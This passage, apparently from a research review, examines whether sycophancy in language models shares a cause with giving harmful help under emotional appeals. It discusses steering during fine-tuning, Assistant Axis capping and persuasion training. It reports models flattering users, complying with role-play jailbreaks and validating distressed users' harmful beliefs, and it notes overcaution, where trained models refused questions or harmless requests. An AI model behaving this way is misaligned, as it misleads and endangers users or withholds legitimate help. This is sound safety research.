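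Each model answered every request twice, once with instructions to be sycophantic and once with instructions to be independent. The team used 1,400 of these pairs to choose the feature. They scored each feature in each reply by averaging its five highest activations, so that a long reply wouldn't score higher just for being long. They then chose the feature with the largest average contrast:

contrast(feature) = average over all pairs of (score in the sycophantic reply − score in the independent reply)

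If a feature scored 6 when the tutor confirmed the closer-to-the-Sun story and 1 when it corrected the student, that pair would contribute 5 to the average.

Steering confirmed that the chosen features influence behaviour. In the 2B model, adding the feature turned 87.7% of initially independent replies sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of initially sycophantic replies independent. Replies that became repetitive or unclear didn't count as successes.

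### Why adding the feature leaves less sycophancy

The team then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. One version was trained normally and became very sycophantic. For other versions, the team added the sycophancy feature to the activations throughout training and removed it before testing. These "protected" versions were less sycophantic than the normally trained one.

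Adding a sycophancy feature during training makes a model less sycophantic afterwards because training changes the weights only as much as it must to reproduce the examples. If the feature already pushes the model towards flattery from outside the weights, the weights have less to learn. When the researchers remove the feature, the part of the flattery it produced disappears too.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which sycophancy is a single number:

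learned amount = [w × (target − β) + ρ × start] / (w + ρ)

Here, start is the amount in the original model, target is the amount the training examples call for, and β is the amount the researchers add during training. The weight w is how strongly training pulls the model towards the examples, and ρ is how strongly the model resists change. Suppose start is 2 units of sycophancy, target is 10, and w and ρ are equal. Ordinary training leaves the model with 6 units. If the researchers add 4 units during training, the model itself ends up with only 4. If they subtract 4 instead, the model has to make up the difference and ends up with 8.

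The experiment showed the same reversal. At modest strengths, adding the feature during training made the model less sycophantic afterwards, and subtracting it made the model more sycophantic. On a test of 400 prompts, the 35B model gave 345 sycophantic replies (86.3%) after ordinary training and 131 (32.8%) after training with the feature at a strength of 5. The rate fell by 53.5 percentage points, or 62.0% in relative terms. The paper prints both with a percent sign, so they are easy to confuse.

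*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about the mechanism from another model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained it on malicious replies and measured which way the training pushed its activations. The training normally pushed them towards a direction for "evil", but pushed them away from it when that direction had already been added as protection. Cancelling this push away weakened the protection but didn't remove it. The model's score for malice rose from 23.6 to 43.2 out of 100, compared with about 90 without protection. Compensation of the kind Wang and colleagues describe is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

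### Refusal of plain requests

Wang and colleagues measured direct refusal with 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard set. They counted a reply as compliance if it gave any usable help, even with a warning attached. They counted repetitive or unclear replies as neither compliance nor refusal.

Reducing sycophancy didn't consistently increase direct refusal. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points, while direct refusal rose by only 1.7 points, from 237 to 242 requests. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and direct refusal by 7.1 points. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less often. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic, but they directly refused about as often as they did after ordinary training.

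*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from using the same kind of protection on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy fell most in Llama, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5 14B, one measure of harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% while another rose from 42% to 59%. Every model improved on at least one benchmark and got worse on another, so a researcher who used only one could have reported either result.

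Making models more sycophantic also has little effect on results in this kind of test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to agree with users' opinions. The models' scores on measures of bad behaviour, including harmful answers to plain requests, rose by less than five points. Warmth training similarly left refusal of the AdvBench requests almost unchanged.

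Suppressing refusal, the reverse intervention, has had mixed effects on sycophancy. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that doing so by steering made models significantly more sycophantic, whereas Sun, Yan and colleagues found that it made Llama agree with users less. Neither result shows that reducing sycophancy would strengthen refusal.

### The same requests with an appeal

Wang and colleagues then added one of four short appeals to each of the 296 requests. One praised the model, one asked it to trust the user, one said the user depended on it, and one expressed disappointment in assistants that refuse. Each request had the same appeal for every version of a model. The automated judge saw the original request and the reply but not the appeal, so the appeal couldn't sway the judge directly.

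Ordinary training on sycophantic replies lowered the rate of refusal under pressure in all three models, by 7.8 percentage points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. The selected protected versions refused more often than the versions with ordinary training, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points respectively.

The original 35B model refused 272 of the requests under pressure, the sycophantic version refused 190, and the protected version refused 268. The protection therefore recovered 78 of the 82 lost refusals, or 95%. The paper also describes this gain of 26.4 percentage points as a 41.1% improvement, which is relative to the sycophantic version's 190 refusals.

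"Recovered" is slightly misleading. The team trained each protected version from the original model, with the feature present throughout, so the technique prevented most of the loss rather than repairing a model that was already sycophantic.

These results also come from different protected versions than the results for plain requests. For plain requests, the strengths were 5 for the 2B model, 40 for the 9B model and 5 for the 35B model. For requests with an appeal, they were 10, 80 and 30. The 35B model's gains of 1.7 points without an appeal and 26.4 with one therefore come from different versions, and comparing them would exaggerate the difference.

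### Calculating the appeal effect

Fortunately, the paper's appendix gives both refusal rates for the versions in the pressure test, which makes it possible to calculate the appeal effect. If every reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, the appeal effect equals direct refusal minus refusal under pressure. For the three versions of the 35B model:

original: 88.9% − 91.9% = −3.0 points

sycophantic: 80.4% − 64.2% = 16.2 points

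protected: 85.8% − 90.5% = −4.7 points

The appeals thus made the original model refuse slightly more often. After sycophancy training, they made it refuse much less often, but with the protection they again made it refuse slightly more often. Sycophancy training raised the appeal effect by 19.3 points, and the protection prevented the entire increase.

The table shows the same calculation for all three models, using the exact counts.

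| Model | Version | Direct refusal | Refusal under pressure | Appeal effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 41.9% | 65.2% | −23.3 |
| 2B | Sycophantic | 41.9% | 57.4% | −15.5 |
| 2B | Protected | 75.7% | 75.0% | +0.7 |
| 9B | Original | 87.2% | 90.9% | −3.7 |
| 9B | Sycophantic | 78.4% | 65.5% | +12.8 |
| 9B | Protected | 76.7% | 80.1% | −3.4 |
| 35B | Original | 88.9% | 91.9% | −3.0 |
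| 35B | Sycophantic | 80.4% | 64.2% | +16.2 |
| 35B | Protected | 85.8% | 90.5% | −4.7 |

The 9B and 35B models behaved as expected if sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals are the same disposition. When the models became more sycophantic, they gave in to appeals much more often, and when the researchers limited the sycophancy, the effect of appeals returned to about its original level. The 9B model is the clearer case because limiting its sycophancy helped only under pressure. The version with limited sycophancy refused many more requests with an appeal than the sycophantic version did, but slightly fewer plain requests.

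Some replies were neither refusals nor compliance, so the calculation is approximate. But a comparison of individual requests confirms that the 35B model gave harmful help. The sycophantic and protected versions both refused 235 of the requests when there was no appeal. With the appeal, 54 of these requests got harmful help from only the sycophantic version, and none got it from only the protected version.

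The 2B model doesn't fit the pattern. Appeals made even its sycophantic version refuse more often, and its protected version had the highest appeal effect of the three 2B versions despite being the least sycophantic. The effect was that high because the protection raised direct refusal by 33.8 points, about twice as much as it raised refusal under pressure. At half the strength, the protection had reduced direct refusal by 7.1 points. A swing that large suggests that the stronger injection changed something about refusal itself in this model, not only its response to pressure.

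An appeal effect near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out. With an appeal, the protected 2B version gave harmful help with 26 of the requests that it had refused without one. Its total stayed almost level, so it must also have refused at least 24 requests only when the appeal was present.

It is less clear why appeals increased refusal in the original models. Three of the four texts mention refusal, which may have marked the request as something assistants usually turn down. If so, an appeal that didn't mention refusal might have worked better, and the appeal effects in the table would be too low.

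### Were harmful requests among the examples?

A fix for sycophancy counts as carrying over to refusal only if it didn't target harmful requests directly, and Wang and colleagues' fix partly did. Of the 1,400 pairs they used to find the sycophancy feature, 200 contrasted a reply that complied with a harmful request against a more cautious one. The feature might therefore represent harmful compliance as well as flattery. Adding it during training could then have protected refusal directly, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

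The same overlap affects the sycophancy scores, since 57 of the 400 test prompts were harmful requests, but it can't explain most of the improvement. The protected 35B version at a strength of 5 gave 214 fewer sycophantic replies than the version with ordinary training. Even if all 57 harmful prompts contributed to that fall, at least 157 of the 214 came from the other six kinds of situation.

It matters more whether the 1,000 sycophantic training replies include help with harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues don't describe the replies' make-up. They call the 400 test prompts a holdout, which usually means prompts set aside from the same pool as the training examples, and those prompts cover all seven situations almost equally. If the training examples did too, about 143 of them showed the model helping with something harmful. Wang and colleagues say the main training set had no dedicated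 examples of refusal, but this doesn't rule out examples of compliance.

If the training data included harmful compliance, the fall in refusal would show that the models had learned from those examples, not that sycophancy had spread to a new kind of request. Direct refusal fell by 8.8 points in the 9B model and 8.4 in the 35B model after ordinary training, more than the change Baek and colleagues found after training on opinion questions. The difference would make sense if only Wang and colleagues' data included harmful requests, but the models and the tests also differed.

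Even so, examples of harmful compliance wouldn't easily explain why refusal fell about three times as much under pressure as without it. The models might have learned a weak tendency to help with harmful requests that affected their answers only when something else also favored compliance. To test this, the team could repeat the experiment with the harmful requests removed from both the search for the feature and the training data. If the protected models still resisted appeals better, the fix would have carried over to requests it never covered.

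A technique can also reduce both failings without either improvement causing the other. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a prompt the same way with and without an irrelevant addition, such as a user's opinion or text meant to bypass safeguards. This reduced both sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, but they trained and tested separate models for the two problems. They didn't measure whether a model trained only against sycophancy refused more harmful requests.

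### Did the protection prevent sycophancy or prevent learning?

Adding a feature during training may also stop a model from learning other things in the same examples. Grant and colleagues tested this by writing their malicious training replies entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. When they added the "evil" direction at their usual strength, the share fell to 50.8%, even though capitals are unrelated to malice. Stronger settings blocked most of the malice but also the capitals.

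In the same experiments, adding the "evil" direction while a model learned from sycophantic replies also reduced its sycophancy score, from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy direction, added at a lower strength, reduced it to 56.2. A drop in sycophancy after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the added direction represents sycophancy.

Tang and colleagues found an even larger side effect with hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. They trained models on hallucinated answers and added a hallucination direction. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Both models still hallucinated in most answers. The researchers suggest that training on hallucinated answers damaged refusal, and that the added direction mostly counteracted the damage.

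Wang and colleagues' result could have a similar explanation. Fine-tuning on sycophantic replies weakened the models' refusal under pressure, and a strong injection may have kept them from learning whatever in the data caused this. The protected 35B version would then both resemble the original model and be less sycophantic because it had learned less from the examples in general.

Random features are a check on this, because they can disturb training without representing sycophancy. At strengths of 1, 2 and 5, they controlled sycophancy much less effectively than the chosen feature. In the 35B model, the average gap in sycophancy between subtracting and adding a feature was 41.0 points for the chosen feature, but at most 15.0 for three random ones. The chosen feature's advantage in that model could disappear at higher strengths. Random features could also increase direct refusal as much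 as the chosen feature did, or more.

The pressure test used a strength of 30 for the 35B model, but the team had seen no obvious decline in the quality of the replies only at strengths up to 15. Any decline at 30 can't have been severe, since only 2.0% of this version's replies on the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear. But the paper reports no results for random features under pressure at any strength, so nobody can tell how much of the 26.4-point gain depends on the sycophancy feature.

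The experiment also lacks a version of the model trained on the same requests with independent replies. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the loss of refusal came from sycophancy and how much from fine-tuning itself.

### Appeals that also give orders

All four texts appealed to the model's concern or loyalty and also told it to answer the request directly. If the student in the tutoring example ends her guilt appeal by telling the tutor to give her the answer, the tutor may respond to the guilt appeal or to the order.

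This matters because a model with a general tendency to comply would obey the order regardless of the appeal. Half of the training examples taught the models to follow ordinary instructions, so the "sycophantic" versions were also trained to obey. The researchers added the sycophancy feature during those examples too, which could have limited how much the protected versions learned to obey. The appeal effects of 12.8 and 16.2 points might therefore come partly, or even mostly, from the order.

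The fall in refusals of plain requests gives some support to this explanation, since a more obedient model should refuse fewer of them. But a plain request is already an instruction, and the added text reduced refusal much further. Either a second, more explicit order makes a large difference or the emotional part has its own effect. Separating these possibilities would require two more versions of each request, one with only the order and one with only the appeal. Such controls are necessary because even a polite lead-in could greatly change compliance in the Wharton experiments.

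The paper also combines the results for appeals based on praise, trust, dependence and disappointment, which could hide one appeal that worked very well and another that backfired. Separate results could help distinguish approval-seeking from concern for the user. Dividing the 296 requests would have left about 74 per appeal, enough to detect large differences between appeals.

### How the team chose the versions

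The team chose versions for the test of plain requests by their sycophancy scores and reply quality, without using the refusal results. They call the protected versions in the pressure test exploratory, and the paper gives no comparable rule for choosing them. If the team tried several strengths and kept the ones that refused most often under pressure, the reported gains would be too high.

The statistical analysis doesn't remove this problem. On requests that both versions refused without an appeal, the protected 35B version gave harmful help 23.0 percentage points less often than the sycophantic version (95% confidence interval 17.4 to 28.5). The interval covers the uncertainty from using a limited set of requests. It doesn't cover the choice of strength or, because the team used only one random seed, the variation between training runs.

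A gain this large probably isn't just the result of a lucky choice, particularly as the 9B model also improved. The exact size of the gain is much less certain, because a small change in the setting can matter a lot. The 2B model's direct refusal moved in opposite directions at strengths of 5 and 10.

Under pressure, the versions with the feature subtracted refused about as often as the versions with ordinary training. For the 2B and 9B models, the team had deliberately chosen versions whose sycophancy was within two points of the level after ordinary training. These results therefore don't show whether more sycophancy would make those models give in more often, as we would expect if sycophancy and giving in to appeals shared a disposition.

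## Stabilising the assistant character and training against persuasion

Wang and colleagues trained against sycophancy and then tested responses to emotional appeals. Two other approaches are to keep a model in its usual character as an assistant and to teach it when to change its mind in an argument. If either approach reduced both sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals without changing much else, that would be evidence that the two share a cause.

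### A direction for the assistant character

A language model can play many characters because it first learns to predict all kinds of human writing. Later training makes it play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how closely the model keeps to that character. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

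They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself.

In all three models, the largest difference among the roles ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The ordinary assistant was close to the professional end. The team therefore defined the axis by subtraction:

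Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other roles

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, for example, began to generate a birthplace and years of work experience for itself. The axis also seems to exist before the training that produces assistants. When the team added it to versions of Gemma and Llama without that training, the models' self-descriptions more often mentioned being a therapist or consultant, and being friendly and kind, so a model close to the assistant end isn't necessarily cold.

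### Conversations with distressed users

The team tested what moves a model along the axis by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that led to the largest shifts away from the assistant end.

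The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Practical questions tended to bring the models back to the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a criminal adviser until a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the replays. An emotional plea for harmful help usually contains a practical request too, which could partly reverse the drift at the moment the harmful request is made.

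In a separate experiment, the team asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but demons gave more harmful answers, so distance doesn't fully explain the result.

These results don't show that distress leads models to give harmful help. The drift that preceded harmful answers came from assigned roles, and the team didn't ask the same harmful questions after the emotional conversations. When Miao and colleagues added distress to single messages, models refused more often. Distress may have a different effect in long conversations, but that needs to be tested separately.

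### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues then prevented the models from moving too far from the assistant end. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when they fall below a set point on the axis:

new activation = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2, the formula moves a model at 0.5 up by 1.5 and leaves a model at 3 unchanged. The team set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

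The researchers tested capping on 1,100 adversarial prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply and then ask for something harmful. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions asked without an assigned character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. With capping, the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

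Even after a 60% reduction, between a quarter and a third of these prompts would still get harmful answers. The team also tried many settings and chose the one that did best on these tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new tests.

Capping also changed three conversations with vulnerable simulated users. Without it, Qwen encouraged one user's belief that they had found a new kind of mind in the AI, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen also supported a traumatised user's withdrawal from other people, and Llama endorsed a lonely user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged about AI consciousness, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

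Of the study's examples, these conversations come closest to showing both failings, since the models validated harmful ideas in an emotional setting. But they are individual examples, and the users wanted support for their beliefs and plans rather than help that a model would normally refuse.

Drift can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B on different descriptions of how AI users behave. All four resulting models shifted along the Assistant Axis, but capping didn't change how strongly they endorsed what they had learned. A model's drift during an emotional conversation is therefore weak evidence that the drift caused its reply, unless capping also changes the reply.

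### Sceptical roles against sycophancy

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the role directions released by Lu and colleagues could reduce sycophancy. Each direction was the model's average activation in a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. For comparison, the researchers built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer.

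The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model then chooses between two answers. The main measure was the log-odds of the answer that matched the user's opinion. The team tuned the steering strength for each direction mostly on other questions. The table shows how much steering changed the log-odds and the share of matching answers. Without steering, that share was 59.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 84% for Qwen 3 32B.

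| Direction | Gemma: log-odds | Gemma: matching answers (points) | Qwen: log-odds | Qwen: matching answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's reduction in log-odds for Gemma and 98% for Qwen. If we instead count the answers the models chose, the roles achieved about 103% of the reduction for Gemma and 62% for Qwen. Qwen's figure is lower on this measure because the judge direction weakened Qwen's preference for agreeing without changing many of its choices.

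The role directions were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosines below 0.17, so they are clearly not copies of it. They may still reduce sycophancy by the same mechanism, because, as Kelkar and colleagues point out, two directions can be geometrically separate and still act on the same later step.

Other results make it unlikely that the roles lie on a single scale from agreeable to critical. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had little effect, although it should have increased sycophancy if there were such a scale. Adding the scientist and contrarian directions reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them reduced it. Random directions also reduced Qwen's log-odds by widely varying amounts, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

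The Assistant Axis reduced the log-odds by 0.38 in Gemma and by 2.41 in Qwen, more than the purpose-built direction did. Lu and colleagues define the axis as pointing towards the default assistant, whereas the sceptic direction points from the assistant to another character. If Kelkar and colleagues kept that definition, Qwen became less sycophantic whether it moved towards the default assistant or away from it.

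In a small check, Qwen still judged all 16 true and false claims correctly when steered with the sceptic or judge direction, so the sceptical roles didn't simply make it contradict everything. This is encouraging because other steering against sycophancy has reduced agreement with plain facts.

### One weakness or a shared remedy?

In Qwen, keeping the model near the assistant end of the axis reduces harmful answers, and adding the same axis reduces agreement with users' opinions. These results are consistent with a shared internal cause, but also with separate ones, because a change of character changes many habits at once. If the tutor took on the manner of an examiner, it would probably both withhold the quiz answers and correct the student's mistake about the seasons, even if its earlier failures had separate causes.

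The harmful prompts also worked by assigning the model a character, which is a different kind of pressure from guilt or affection. Lu and colleagues didn't test capping against emotional appeals, and Kelkar and colleagues didn't test their role directions on harmful requests.

The consistency training by Irpan and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because they tried two versions on both sycophancy and adversarial prompts. One trained the model to give the same replies with and without the irrelevant addition, and the other trained it to have the same activations as it read the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, both worked about equally well against sycophancy. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 62.1% to 74.0% with matched replies and to 73.3% with matched activations.

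The two versions were far from equal against adversarial prompts. On one set, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 88.8% to 33.7% with matched replies, but only to 72.4% with matched activations. If a single mechanism caused both failures, the two versions should have been about equally good at fixing each. But the difference may have a technical cause. The activation-matching version could train only on the part of the prompt after the last inserted text, which leaves little to train on when the adversarial text comes at the end.

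In Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching replies cut the success rate of adversarial prompts on the same set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. Its resistance to sycophancy rose only from 86.0% to 89.2%. Together, these experiments fit two problems with some shared remedies better than a single weakness.

### Does resisting persuasion reduce sycophancy?

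The reverse approach is to train a model to withstand persuasion and then see whether it becomes less sycophantic. For one form of sycophancy, giving way to pushback on facts, it does. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions, using logic, emotional appeals or claims to credibility. At each turn, they generated several alternative replies, which produced a branching tree of conversations. They scored a reply by whether it was correct and by how many correct answers followed from it:

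score(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of all replies directly below it

A reply that only disagreed with a false claim could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting bad arguments, and a balanced version also learned from examples of accepting good ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

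| Version | Accuracy before and after the user expresses doubt | Right answers kept against a false claim | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The balanced model stopped giving way to mere doubt and also accepted more corrections. Training only for resistance made the model stubborn, and in some runs it refused to answer questions. In a test without justified corrections, the resistance-only model's steady accuracy under doubt would look like a cure for sycophancy.

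The researchers also found that the probabilities a balanced 8B model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one correctly predicted, about 96% of the time, whether it would change its answer. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. The training therefore seems to teach a model to weigh rival claims. This would help the tutor with the closer-to-the-Sun story, but a guilt appeal for the quiz answers contains no rival claim.

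*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to safety. A model answered multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and about which response to a risky situation is safe, and a user then argued up to three times for a different answer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer, averaged over seven kinds of message.

| Version | Knowledge: right to wrong | Knowledge: wrong to right | Safety: right to wrong | Safety: wrong to right |
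|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resistance only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked much better on safety than on knowledge. The model originally answered only 37.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, so it may often have had no firm answer to compare with the user's.

Both kinds of training also raised the share of safe answers before any attempt at persuasion, from 72.0% to about 90%. But the training included safety questions of the same type, so this isn't an example of training carrying over to new problems. Choosing the safest option from a list is also easier than refusing a user's harmful request.

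### Resistance to pressure and openness to evidence

A better reward can encourage a model both to use evidence and to resist pressure. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) paired each question with two passages that supported opposite answers, while a supposed authority insisted on the same answer regardless of the passage. They rewarded a model for replying as it would to the same passage without the pressure, so it would lose reward for ignoring the passage or deferring to the authority.

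Although the training covered only explicit claims of authority, it reduced errors by up to 17 percentage points on questions where an ordinary user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers interpret this as evidence that they had changed a general mechanism for social agreement. The result shows transfer between two forms of sycophancy, but both involve someone asserting an answer, so it is weaker evidence about flattery, comfort or harmful requests.

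It is difficult to train a model to resist pressure while still accepting justified corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, on four sets of questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 points on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Training for both goals helped, but they still did not both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Training against pressure made Qwen3 8B, which was already hard to sway, give way more often on all four sets.

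Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours use some of the same parts of the model. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for each behaviour were the same, and the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. The true overlap is probably smaller, because the team compared each behaviour with a conversation that had no follow-up message, so anything in the model that responds to any follow-up message would appear in both results.

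The length of the reply also affects whether two behaviours look related. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like one tendency to change the answer, and reducing one reduces the other. With enough room to reason, they behave like separate tendencies. Tests that measure a model's preference before it has written anything, as Kelkar and colleagues' test did, could therefore make separate behaviours look like one. A comparison of sycophancy with yielding to emotional appeals could have the same problem.

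### Emotional appeals in persuasion training

Emotional appeals were among the weakest messages in Tan and colleagues' tests. Before training, appeals to negative emotions such as fear and guilt changed right answers to wrong ones 65.9% of the time in seven open models, compared with 76.0% when the user just repeated the wrong answer. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the same appeals worked slightly more often than repetition (34.7% compared with 32.2%) but less often than evidence-based arguments (40.9%).

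However, these appeals concerned the consequences of believing something, such as the pain that smoking causes a family. They didn't blame the model or express affection for it. The results after training combine emotional messages with the other kinds, so they don't show how much resistance to emotional appeals improved. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also tests fine-tuned models with emotional appeals, but averages its robustness scores over logical, credibility-based, emotional and repeated appeals.

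No one appears to have trained a model specifically to refuse harmful requests that come with emotional appeals and then tested whether it became less sycophantic. Much of the test material already exists, such as the 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to invite unwarranted agreement, some of which use emotional pressure or flattery.

The training examples would need to exclude false beliefs and requests for praise, and they would need to reward the model for accepting good reasons. For example, the tutor would learn to withhold the quiz answers from a disappointed student but release them once the class had taken the quiz. If yielding to appeals and sycophancy are one disposition, this training should also make the tutor correct the student's mistake about the seasons more often, without making it less willing to accept her corrections when she is right.
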